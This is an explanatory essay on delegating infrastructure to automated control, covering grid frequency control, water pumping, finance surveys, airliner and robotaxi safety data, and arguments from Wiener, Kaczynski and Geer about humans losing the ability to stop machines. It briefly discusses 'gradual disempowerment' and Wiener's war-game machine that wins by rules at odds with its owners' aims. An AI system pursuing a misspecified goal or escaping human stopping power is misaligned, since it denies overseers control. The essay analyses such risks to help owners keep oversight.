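# Whether Institutions and Infrastructure Should Be Built for Automated Control

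## What automated control is and what it means to tolerate it

In automated control, a machine measures a process, decides what to do and acts, without a person approving each action. Thermostats do this in houses and autopilots do it in aircraft. On electricity grids, computers adjust the output of power stations every few seconds while operators watch from a control room. An operator is a person who watches an automated process and can intervene in it. The owner is the company or public body that runs the service and is accountable for it.

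The owner must decide whether to let software run the service, perhaps more cheaply and with fewer mistakes than a tired night shift. The owner must also say what happens to customers when the software is wrong, or when it is unavailable because a server has failed or a digger has cut a cable. People usually notice quickly when software is unavailable, but software that is wrong keeps acting, and the screens may look normal while it does.

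### The control loop

Nearly all automated control has the same basic structure. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the air temperature, compares the reading with 20 and switches the boiler on if the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, and the thermostat measures again. Engineers call the target the setpoint, and they call the difference between the target and the reading the error. This cycle is a feedback loop because each action affects the next measurement.

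Such a loop can correct for events that nobody programmed into it, such as an open window or ten guests, but not for a bad reading. If the thermostat hangs in a patch of winter sun, the house goes cold even though the device is working as designed.

The grid uses the same loop with far more at stake. In North America, the measured quantity is frequency, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second), according to *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's grid. Frequency shows whether supply matches demand, because it rises above 60 when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply too little.

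Several mechanisms act on grid frequency, at different speeds. When a large generator drops out, which NERC says happens somewhere every day, frequency starts to fall. The spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall by giving up some of its energy. Within seconds, devices called governors respond on individual generators. NERC likens them to cruise control in a car. Each governor senses the lower frequency at its own generator and raises that generator's output. With a typical setting, a generator would go to full output if frequency fell by 5 per cent, or 3 hertz.

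Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control does that over minutes, using software in a regional control centre that gathers readings every two to six seconds and signals power stations to raise or lower their output. A dispatcher can make further adjustments by hand. Control over longer periods, from ten minutes to hours, is mostly a matter of getting reserves in place for the next failure.

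The software needs a single error to reduce, as the thermostat does. For a region with neighbours it is the area control error, or ACE. Leaving out small corrections for faulty meters and drifting clocks, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net flow − scheduled net flow) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Power flowing out of the region counts as positive and power flowing in as negative. *B* is the region's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz that represents the region's duty to help keep the shared frequency steady. The 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. In NERC's worked example, a region with a bias of −50 has bought 300 megawatts, but 310 are flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first part of the formula gives −10 and the second adds 5, so ACE is −5, which means the region should generate 5 megawatts more.

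That looks backwards, as NERC admits, because frequency is already slightly high. But the region is taking 10 megawatts more than it bought, and its duty to help lower frequency accounts for only 5 of them. An operator who went by frequency alone would wrongly overrule the software here. Anyone responsible for catching the software's mistakes has to understand the calculation well enough to know when an odd-looking answer is correct.

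If frequency keeps falling despite all this, relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second of frequency reaching a threshold. People choose the threshold and the blocks in advance, not on the day.

### Advising, acting under supervision and acting alone

Google's data centres have used the same line of software in more than one of these roles. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment such as fans. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy. This saving came before cooling was under automated control, when the software was an adviser and a person still approved the changes.

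Then Google removed the approval step. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the newer system as directly controlling the cooling, and MIT Technology Review reported that it was managing several sites "all by itself". But ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* adds that a human could take over if an action seemed too risky. This is action under supervision, because no one approves each step but someone can stop the machine. Readers can't tell from the word "autonomous" in a headline whether a system has such a person.

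A machine acts alone when nobody can step in before its action takes effect. The governors on generators act alone because they respond in milliseconds to seconds, much faster than any operator, and so do the relays that cut off customers. Having staff in the control room changes this only if they have enough time and information to judge the action and the means to stop it. If a decision takes a minute to understand, for example, someone with four seconds to object can't supervise it.

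The degree of delegation can differ from one action to the next, so a single service can include every degree. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes such a mixture. It is guidance for infrastructure owners from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and the US National Security Agency joined in releasing it (NSA, 2025). In the guidance, some models give operators recommendations across a whole site, while small, pre-trained models inside local controllers do tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically sit on the business side, and the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational settings.

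Much of the automation in infrastructure involves no learning. A thermostat, for example, follows a simple rule. The agencies warn that it may be difficult to find out why a learned model acted as it did, and they list longer recovery times among the consequences. Two controllers with the same permissions can therefore cause very different problems when they fail, so the kind of software matters as well as the degree of delegation.

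### The two meanings of "tolerate"

Tolerating automated control can mean that the owner of a function lets a machine act in it. Engineers use the word differently when they speak of tolerating a fault. In their sense, a service tolerates automated control if its essential function continues when that control fails.

It is possible to admit automated control without having a fallback, a second way to deliver the service that is often manual and slower. A family does this when they install a smart thermostat on a boiler that has no manual switch. If the thermostat fails in January, they have no heat, even though the boiler still works. A switch on the boiler would have given them a fallback. People can depend just as heavily on machines where they still make the decisions themselves. During the American ground stop of 13 November 2026, trouble in a data network halted departures for more than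 four hours, according to Hindustan Times' *How one router flooding the FAA's network forced a nationwide US ground stop*.

For the grid, the second meaning is a written obligation. NERC's reliability standard *Loss of Control Center Functionality* requires grid operators to have a plan for operating without their main control centre. The backup must be fully working within two hours of the loss, and the main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. Operators must test the plan once a year, timing the changeover and running on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The plan must say who has the authority to order the move, and a copy must be kept at both sites.

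Two hours is a long time on a system that can get into trouble in seconds. The gap is bearable partly because governors keep responding to the frequency they sense locally, without a signal from a control centre. But they cannot restore the frequency to 60 hertz, and the plan must set out what staff do in the meantime.

The standard also has limits. NERC does not require a third arrangement while either the main or the backup is out of action, so the standard does not cover losing both at once. It also deals much better with a loss of control than with control that is working incorrectly. NERC sensibly requires operators to keep the backup consistent with the main centre, so that staff who arrive in a hurry find the same tools. But two centres that don't depend on each other could still run identical software, and an error in that software would be present at both sites.

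### Efficiency, fragility, resilience and tight coupling

These words come up in most disputes about automation, and a car is enough to explain them.

Efficiency means getting the same result from fewer resources. A driver who takes the spare wheel out of the boot burns slightly less fuel on every trip. Resilience is the ability of a service to keep its essential function through a failure and to recover afterwards. With the spare on board, a puncture delays the driver by half an hour and means a slow drive to the garage. There is always a case for removing the spare because it isn't needed on almost every trip.

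Fragility is the tendency of a service to fail badly outside the conditions it was designed for. Summer tyres, for example, grip well on a warm road but hardly at all on ice. If a car has never been driven in winter, ten years without an accident is little evidence of how its tyres would handle ice. Likewise, an automated service's good record in ordinary conditions is little evidence of how it will perform in unusual ones.

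Tight coupling is a link between parts so direct that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. If two cars are travelling two metres apart at motorway speed and the first brakes hard, the second hits it before its driver's foot reaches the pedal. A longer gap would prevent the crash, but fewer cars would fit on the road.

Coupling also has advantages, which NERC explains by comparing the power grid to a water system, with the level in the storage tanks standing for frequency. A water utility on its own must keep enough standby pumping capacity to replace its largest running pump if that pump fails. Utilities that connect their systems can share this capacity, so each spends less on it. They also become more reliable, because losing one pump (or one generator) lowers the level less in a large system than in a small one. But connected utilities all share one level. If one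 region of the grid generates too little, frequency drops for its neighbours as well, and the effect of a sudden loss crosses the whole interconnected grid in a few seconds.

AI may tighten such links. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that unreliable AI in industrial control could increase the risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions". Whether that happens in a given service depends a good deal on how much slack there is between one action and the next. A grid's slack is the energy in its spinning machinery, which lasts for seconds, while a water system can draw on its tanks for longer.

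### A water company with a decision to make

A hypothetical water company serves one million people through 120 pumping stations. Its software measures tank levels and pipe pressures, compares them with targets, and proposes which pumps to run and which valves to open. An operator currently approves each change. The board must decide whether the software may operate the pumps and valves without approval.

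Grid engineers have no time to approve a governor's response, but the board can rely on human approval for most pumping decisions because tanks empty slowly. If full tanks hold twelve hours of ordinary demand, an operator has hours to approve or reject a proposal as the level falls. The company could therefore keep the software as an adviser for most of these decisions, or let it act while an operator watches. But when pressure surges in a pipe, a controller at the station may have to stop a pump within a second or two. In those cases, the company must either let a machine act alone or go without protection.

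Whether the company can tolerate automated control in the second sense depends partly on whether it can restart its pumps by hand before the tanks are empty. Suppose the software fails on an ordinary day and every pump stops. The company has ten technicians, and each needs an hour to reach a station and start its pumps by hand. Together they restart ten stations an hour, so all 120 take twelve hours. If the tanks were full at the start, they last exactly twelve hours, so nobody runs out.

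If the same failure happened with the same software and technicians, but during a heatwave that raised demand by half, full tanks would last eight hours instead of twelve. By then the technicians would have restarted 80 stations, and the other 40 would have empty tanks. If each station serves an equal share of the population, about 333,000 people would have no water.

The tanks may also be less than full when the software fails. One reason to let software run the pumps is that it can save money by pumping when electricity is cheap and letting the tanks run down in between. If the tanks are half full when it fails, even ordinary demand empties them in six hours, when only 60 stations have been restarted. The board could have the software set to keep the tanks fuller, but it would lose part of the saving on every day when nothing goes wrong.

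## Judging how much control has already been handed to computers

The water company's board can still say no. Many other owners can't start from there, because software has been running their service for decades, and an old argument holds that they couldn't go back even if they wanted to. It goes like this:

1. Machines make some decisions better or faster than people do, so people delegate those decisions to them.
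2. The delegated work becomes more complex, until people can no longer do it themselves.
3. People come to depend on the results so heavily that they could not bear to lose them.
4. Switching the machines off therefore stops being a real choice.

According to this argument, people could hand control to computers through a long run of sensible decisions, even if no machine had a will of its own and nobody set out to give power away. The argument is hard to test because no single decision looks like the mistake. Researchers who now warn of "gradual disempowerment", a step-by-step loss of human influence to AI systems, reason in much the same way.

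### Wiener on speed

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* was about control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine could get beyond human control just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but they might reach that understanding long after the machine had finished the job, when it was no use to them.

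An off switch is also useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. He wrote that when a machine works through data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

One of his examples has little to do with speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is the most hopeful case in the article, since anyone could have counted the bottles in the warehouse during those months, and a monthly stocktake would have saved the firm.

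Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their makers came from an IBM checkers program. It scored each possible move on factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, then reviewed past games and adjusted how much each factor counted. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. He concluded that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers, which is a stretch, because a programmer who loses to the machine at checkers can still turn it off.

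Wiener's higher-stakes example was a machine that learns when to launch missiles. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country. Wiener connected this worry about goals to his worry about time, arguing that if people cannot step in once the action has started, they had better be sure beforehand that they gave the machine the right purpose.

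### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation: A Refutation*. He argued that a machine has no will, that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied, and that it produces only what people put into it. Wiener had rejected that last view at the start of his article because he thought it led people to assume they could always interfere.

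Even if Samuel was right about every machine now in service, his reply covers only who sets the goal, not whether anyone could stop the process in time. A governor on a generator has no will, and each of its movements follows from a rule that an engineer chose, but it acts before anyone in the control room could object. Samuel's reply is still useful when something goes wrong, because an owner can't plead that the software wanted something else.

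People can also put something into a machine without seeing what will follow from it. Samuel wrote the rules of his checkers program, but he could have known its next move only by doing its calculations himself. He also made an exception for the occasional malfunction. A malfunction in his program might lose a game, but malfunctions are a large part of what someone running a water supply has to plan for.

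### Dependence, from Kaczynski to Joy

Speed explains why people may fail to stop a machine in an emergency, but not why they would keep it after having months to think about it. That part of the argument relies on dependence, and the best-known statement of it is by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1995.

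In paragraph 173 of his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), Kaczynski argued that people would drift into dependence on machines, rather than knowingly hand over power or have it seized from them. He thought they would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for any person to make sensibly. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide, so nobody would do it.

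Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, discussed the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in 2000. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his. Joy condemned the crimes but admitted, with some discomfort, that he saw merit in the reasoning. The essay then turned to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He chiefly feared things that could copy themselves, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. That conclusion is little help to an owner deciding about pump software, because a city can drift into depending on pumps even though they don't copy themselves.

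In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that the manifesto's case against industrial society relies on several highly implausible premises. He rejects the theory but grants that some of its worries about technology deserve serious attention. Paragraph 173's prediction about dependence doesn't rely on the rest of the manifesto, since it could be true even if industrial life is good for people. The prediction also fits badly with Kaczynski's remedy, because if turning off the machines would be suicide, so would bringing down the industrial system that runs them.

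The passage wrongly treats "the machines" as a single system that can be turned off all at once. In practice, people turn off a particular system at a particular site, and they need not go back to human judgement. A company that loses faith in a learned controller can often replace it with a simpler one that follows fixed rules. Older software may be able to do work that is too complex to do by hand.

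### Geer on dependence and risk

In *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, computer security specialist Dan Geer argues that total risk rises whenever total dependence does. Dependence can also be indirect. A family that always pays in cash still depends on the card network if the baker needs that network to buy flour.

In his account, these chains prevent anyone from estimating how much a society depends on its computers, so people underestimate it and secure the systems only well enough for the short run. Their repairs make the known kinds of failure rarer and lengthen the quiet periods between failures. People mistake the quiet for safety and depend on the systems even more.

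The last step is easy to believe of anyone who has stopped carrying cash. The claim about risk is too strong, though, because dependence affects how much damage a failure does but doesn't determine how often failures happen. If a new system fails a tenth as often as the old one, and each failure does five times the damage, the average yearly loss falls by half. The worst day is still five times worse, and Geer's claim is much safer when applied to that day, which is his concern.

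He is more optimistic than Kaczynski about going back. He argues that most of the older, non-digital ways of doing things still exist and are already paid for. Keeping them is cheap, he says, while rebuilding them after they have decayed would cost more than any country could raise. His main example is cash. In 2018, Massachusetts was the only American state that required shops to accept it. He also supported a Senate bill on running the most critical infrastructure with analogue, disconnected systems.

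Geer is more pessimistic about software that learns. He thinks people should not trust it unless they can find out why it made a decision, and that they have to insist on being able to do so before they depend on it. Once they depend on it, going back to software that doesn't modify itself will be "costly, if even possible". This is a prediction, and he gives no example of an owner who tried to go back and failed. He does mention Microsoft, which held back new products in the early 2000s while it dealt with its security problems, at a cost that Bill Gates put at more than $100 million. Customers kept the Microsoft software they already had, so this was a pause in growth rather than a withdrawal.

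### What British financial firms have delegated

If people delegate whenever machines are better or faster, the results should be easy to find. British regulators have looked for them in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank of England's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86 per cent use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, although the regulators caution that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed.

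A smaller group of 105 firms also answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of their own actions on other systems. Of these firms, 80 per cent used agents that support a person's decision, 46 per cent used agents that act within set rules, and 22 per cent used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent, about two firms, used agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

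Firms are most cautious about letting AI move money. No more than 9 per cent expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI as well as firms. It found that 55 per cent of uses had some degree of automated decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2 per cent, but it is a share of firms rather than uses, so comparing the two can't show whether autonomy has grown.

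Both surveys are about AI, and much automated control does not use it, so these figures do not mean that people make the other 98 per cent of decisions in finance. A bank's software can refuse a card because the account is empty, and a trading program can follow fixed rules that someone wrote twenty years ago. The counts also give every use the same weight, so an autonomous system that screens millions of payments would count the same as one that sorts a department's post.

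A person who approves an agent's action may also know too little to judge it. Only 24 per cent of firms said they deeply understood the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, 凤凰网 reports, and such systems make up 53 per cent of those that firms consider most important. Only around half of the firms that answered in detail told the regulators that they monitor their AI continuously. A firm in this position is much like Wiener's patient with ataxia, because it has the power to stop the system but may lack the information to know when it should.

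### Four questions for any function

A percentage of automated decisions, even an accurate one, doesn't tell an owner whether the service is still under control. Four questions get closer, and an owner can ask them about any function:

- Who can stop it?
- Within what time?
- At what cost?
- What replaces it?

The answer to "who" should be a person or a post with the authority to order a stop and the means to carry it out. If three managers must agree by telephone on a Sunday night, the answer is all three. Owners may be too confident that they can stop their systems. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy EY (2026), 65 per cent said that their organisation could halt an AI agent or cut off its access immediately, but only 52 per cent said that it monitored most or all of its agents live. At least 13 per cent therefore reported having an off switch but not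 live monitoring of most of their agents. These are leaders' own accounts, collected by a firm that sells advice, and they probably make the organisations look better than they are.

Time needs a comparison. People keep control only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm

On an ordinary day, the water company's technicians could restart the last station just as full tanks ran out, but only if they started as soon as the pumps stopped. If the control room takes an hour to notice the failure, the technicians will have restarted 110 stations when the tanks run dry, and about 83,000 people will have no water until the last ten are running.

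A failure can take far longer to notice when the software keeps running but gives wrong answers. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby (2026) describes a lender whose software scores loan applications. The lender moves into a new group of customers, and the scores slowly become less accurate. Every applicant still gets an answer on time, so a monitor that checks only whether the system is running reports no fault. Shelby recommends tracking the incoming applications and the accuracy of the scores, and deciding in advance how much error counts as a failure. Without such a limit, the lender might take a year to notice the problem.

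The harm from stopping a function is whatever people lose while it is off, measured at the worst hour rather than the average one, plus the effort of starting it again. For some systems, nobody is sure how to restart. *On Digital Ubiquity*, a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, mentions that some computer scientists have begun to ask whether the Internet could restart after a total shutdown. It isn't clear what information would be needed where, or how it would get there.

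The replacement has to be able to handle the work, and someone has to have tested it recently. Shelby points out that an AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented and still leave a firm badly exposed if it comes from a single supplier and the firm has never rehearsed working without it. British financial firms seem to be in this position with their cloud suppliers, who rent them computing power. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms rated many of these suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

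Here are the four questions applied to five familiar functions. The entries describe a typical service, and an owner would replace them with its own measured times.

| Function | What runs without approval | Who can stop it, and how fast | Cost of stopping | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid frequency control | The entire first response, within seconds; then the regional software's corrections | Nobody, for the first response; dispatchers can take over from the regional software within minutes | Frequency drifts, and relays cut off customers if it falls too far | Dispatchers who instruct power stations; a backup control centre within two hours |
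| Exchange trading | Matching of buyers and sellers, and many firms' orders; at most 9% of firms have or plan AI agents that execute trades (DIGIT) | A firm can switch off its own program and the exchange can halt the market, but many trades can go through before a person reacts | Investors can't sell when they need the money | Waiting until the market reopens; some deals by telephone |
| Airline flight | Steering and speed for much of a typical flight | Either pilot, almost at once | More work for the crew, perhaps at a bad moment | Flying by hand, if the pilots are in practice |
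| Card payments | Approval or refusal of ordinary purchases, within seconds | The bank or card network; a shopper can only complain afterwards | People without cash can't buy food or fuel | Cash, where shops take it and people carry it |
| Welfare payments | Usually the calculation and the transfer; in some schemes the decision on who qualifies | The agency, up to the day it pays; a wrong refusal may take months to come to light | Claimants miss rent and meals | Caseworkers; repeating the last correct payment while they check |

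Only the trading row gives a percentage for the automated share, and that figure covers AI agents, not older programs that follow fixed rules. For the other functions, the share depends on what one counts. An autopilot might fly for nine-tenths of a flight's minutes, on a route the crew chose. An agency's software might calculate every payment while caseworkers decide who gets one.

Frequency control leaves people the least time to intervene, but this is less alarming than it looks because a governor follows one simple rule that engineers understand well, and a fault in one machine doesn't switch off the others. Trading is the easiest to stop, since most stock exchanges already close every evening. A pilot can quickly turn off the autopilot with a button, but on many modern airliners this removes only part of the automation, and other computers still pass the pilot's movements of the controls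 on to the wings and tail.

Welfare payments are the slowest of the five, and an agency has days to step in. That doesn't make them the safest, because, as in Wiener's bottle factory, nobody is keeping count. Everyone in a grid's control room can see the frequency fall when a generator is lost, but a claim that software wrongly refuses looks like any other refusal. The person who knows it is wrong may have no way to reach anyone who can change it.

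### Whether people have lost their authority

The table supports one part of the argument, that people delegate. Machines carry out much of the work in all five functions, and in some they act too fast for any person to approve. But carrying out the work is different from having authority over it. An owner has authority if it can set the goal, order a stop and keep the service going in some form afterwards.

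In a speech in November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that monitors financial stability, considered whether AI agents mark a "new age of delegation". According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he stressed that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that an agent will pursue some other goal. Shareholders don't lose control of their company by appointing a managing director, but they may lose it if they never read the accounts or if only the director knows how anything works. Owners who delegate to software can lose control in the same way, and faster.

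Switching a system off tonight is different from withdrawing from it over ten years, and the claim that people cannot go back conflates the two. A hospital that can't do without mains electricity tonight can still buy a generator by the spring. When Kaczynski wrote that turning the machines off would amount to suicide, he was describing a sudden shutdown with nothing prepared. A slow withdrawal is possible only if someone will pay for it, and competition may make that unlikely. A bank that had people handle every payment would lose customers to one that didn't. That pressure would be strong, but regulators can change it by requiring every bank to do the same.

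Geer's chains of dependence are a better reason for worry. An agency can return to caseworkers if the telephones work and the banks are open, and a shop can return to cash if the cash machines have power. People may be able to stop each system while the others run, but that doesn't mean they could stop several at once. An owner who plans for the loss of one system has usually assumed that the rest will still work.

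An owner can also lose its authority without deciding to. Suppose the water company's board approves the software and it runs well for eight years. Five of the ten technicians retire, and the board doesn't replace them because nobody has needed to restart a pump by hand in that time. The other five can restart only 60 stations before full tanks run out, so switching off the software and its pumps on an ordinary day would leave half a million people without water. The board still has the right to order the shutdown, but it would have to hire five technicians before it could use that right.

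## Weighing the gains against rare large failures

The board in that example made no foolish decision in any single year. Eight years of good service was evidence that the system was reliable, and five salaries were a substantial saving. Automation also has a strong safety record in industries that count their accidents carefully, and an owner who ignores that record can do harm, because tired and distracted people cause accidents too. But the gains arrive every year, while the worst loss may come once in a working lifetime or never, so most years' accounts show only the gains.

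### Airliners

Airlines have one of the longest records with automated control. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets since 1958 and groups them into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages. A fatal accident is one that kills or seriously injures at least one person.

| Generation | What was new in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
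|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 (from 1964) | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 (from 1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire, with automatic limits on the pilot's commands | 0.04 | 2025 |

The rate fell by a factor of about 60, but not all of the drop is due to automation. The first and last periods are more than forty years apart, and Airbus says that regulation, training and safety culture also improved. For example, training crews to work as a team became standard in the 1980s. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer because both flew over the same ten years, and generation 4's rate was less than a third of generation 3's. But older designs may fly more often for poorer airlines or into worse airports, which would raise their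 rate regardless of their cockpit equipment.

Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Its classification also makes that generation look slightly safer, because it puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, so two automation failures count against the less automated group. Airbus leaves out the June 2025 crash of a generation 4 Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not settled the cause. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the rate, because generation 4 made well over 100 million flights in those ten years.

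The kinds of accident that became rarer are better evidence than the totals. On generation 4 aircraft, computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, such as slowing it until it stalls. Nobody approves each intervention, so the control is fully automated. It is meant to prevent loss of control in flight, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives a rate of fatal accidents of that kind 91 per cent lower than for generation 3. Accidents in which the aircraft ran off the runway fell by 60 per cent. Better training alone would be unlikely to reduce the accidents that the computers were designed to prevent by so much more than others.

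Much of the earlier improvement, between generations 2 and 3, came from displays and terrain warnings that showed pilots where they were but did not control the aircraft. Fatal accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 per cent.

Deaths can rise in a year when the accident rate falls. On the airline association IATA's wider count, accidents fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). IATA attributed the rise to two crashes.

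### Driverless cars

Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare people and machines doing similar driving in the same cities. The newest peer-reviewed comparison of overall crash rates is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the cars had 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. According to Awan's *Waymo research* (2026), two later Waymo papers have also passed peer review, but they are about how time and location affect crash risk.

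The injury crash rate for human drivers includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without the allowance, the 79 per cent reduction would be about 69 per cent. The company's own running count had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The best independent check is a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies must report minor scrapes that a private driver would not, so the researchers read 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68 per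 cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75). The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. The judgements are subjective, although the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

Neither comparison includes freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across driverless operators. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human-driver crashes. The figure was 44 per cent for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

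Some of the human crashes may reflect old cars rather than poor driving, but insurance data allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Crash counts also leave out some harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or pass school buses, and the traffic that empty cars add.

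All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on city streets, but it can't settle whether they have fewer fatal crashes. The human drivers studied by Teoh and colleagues had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but at the human rate, ordinary drivers would expect only about one over that distance and would have none about a third of the time.

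Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. A fleet running one version of a program could make the same mistake in every city at once, and a low average crash rate is weak evidence about the chance of such a failure.

### How saving money creates fragility

Like a driver who carries a spare wheel, the water company could keep spare capacity, such as a standby pump at every station, and keep its tanks full. It could also buy a second control program from a different supplier, so that one programming error would not affect both programs. A manager who cuts these protections would report a saving within a year, but twenty years may pass before anyone learns whether the cuts were a mistake.

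Good automation makes cutting reserves more tempting because it controls the process more precisely. Operators who judge demand by eye need a generous reserve in the water tanks. A program that forecasts demand to within a few per cent can safely let the level drop further on almost any day. But the larger reserve also protects customers from burst mains, power cuts and failures of the program itself, even though nobody justified it on those grounds.

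Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a paper from 1999, turned this kind of trade-off into a mathematical model. They imagined a forest on a square grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The owner wants the highest yield:

yield = share of squares planted − average share burnt

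If the owner plants at random, a sparse forest yields well because each fire burns only a small clump of trees. When trees fill about 59 per cent of a large grid, the clumps join into one that spans the forest. Above that density, extra trees mostly feed the fire, and the yield falls towards zero.

Carlson and Doyle then supposed that the owner knows where sparks usually land. Their procedure planted trees one at a time, each on the square that added most to the expected yield. Without any instruction to leave firebreaks, it produced compact blocks of trees separated by lines of empty squares. The blocks were smaller where sparks were more common, and the yield passed 90 per cent on a grid of 32 by 32 squares.

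That forest copes much better than a random one with the fires its owner expected. But a single tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next block, and a change in where sparks land can start fires in the large blocks. Neither change would matter much in a random forest, because it has no careful arrangement to upset.

Suppose, for example, that a forest has 50 hectares in the west and 50 in the east, with a firebreak between them. Nine fires in ten start in the west, and the owner can afford four more firebreaks. The best plan puts three in the west and one in the east, which makes western blocks of 12.5 hectares and eastern blocks of 25. The average fire then burns 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 13.75 hectares. An even plan, with two firebreaks on each side, would lose 16.7 hectares per fire, so the tuned plan saves about 3. If the weather changes and nine fires in ten start in the east,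 the tuned plan loses 23.75 hectares per fire, while the even plan still loses 16.7.

The owner's plan was right for the fires on record. Carlson and Doyle's remedy is to plant fewer trees, accepting less than the highest yield in exchange for more protection against surprises. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, including forests. They did see the same pattern in computer networks, which keep working after losing a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

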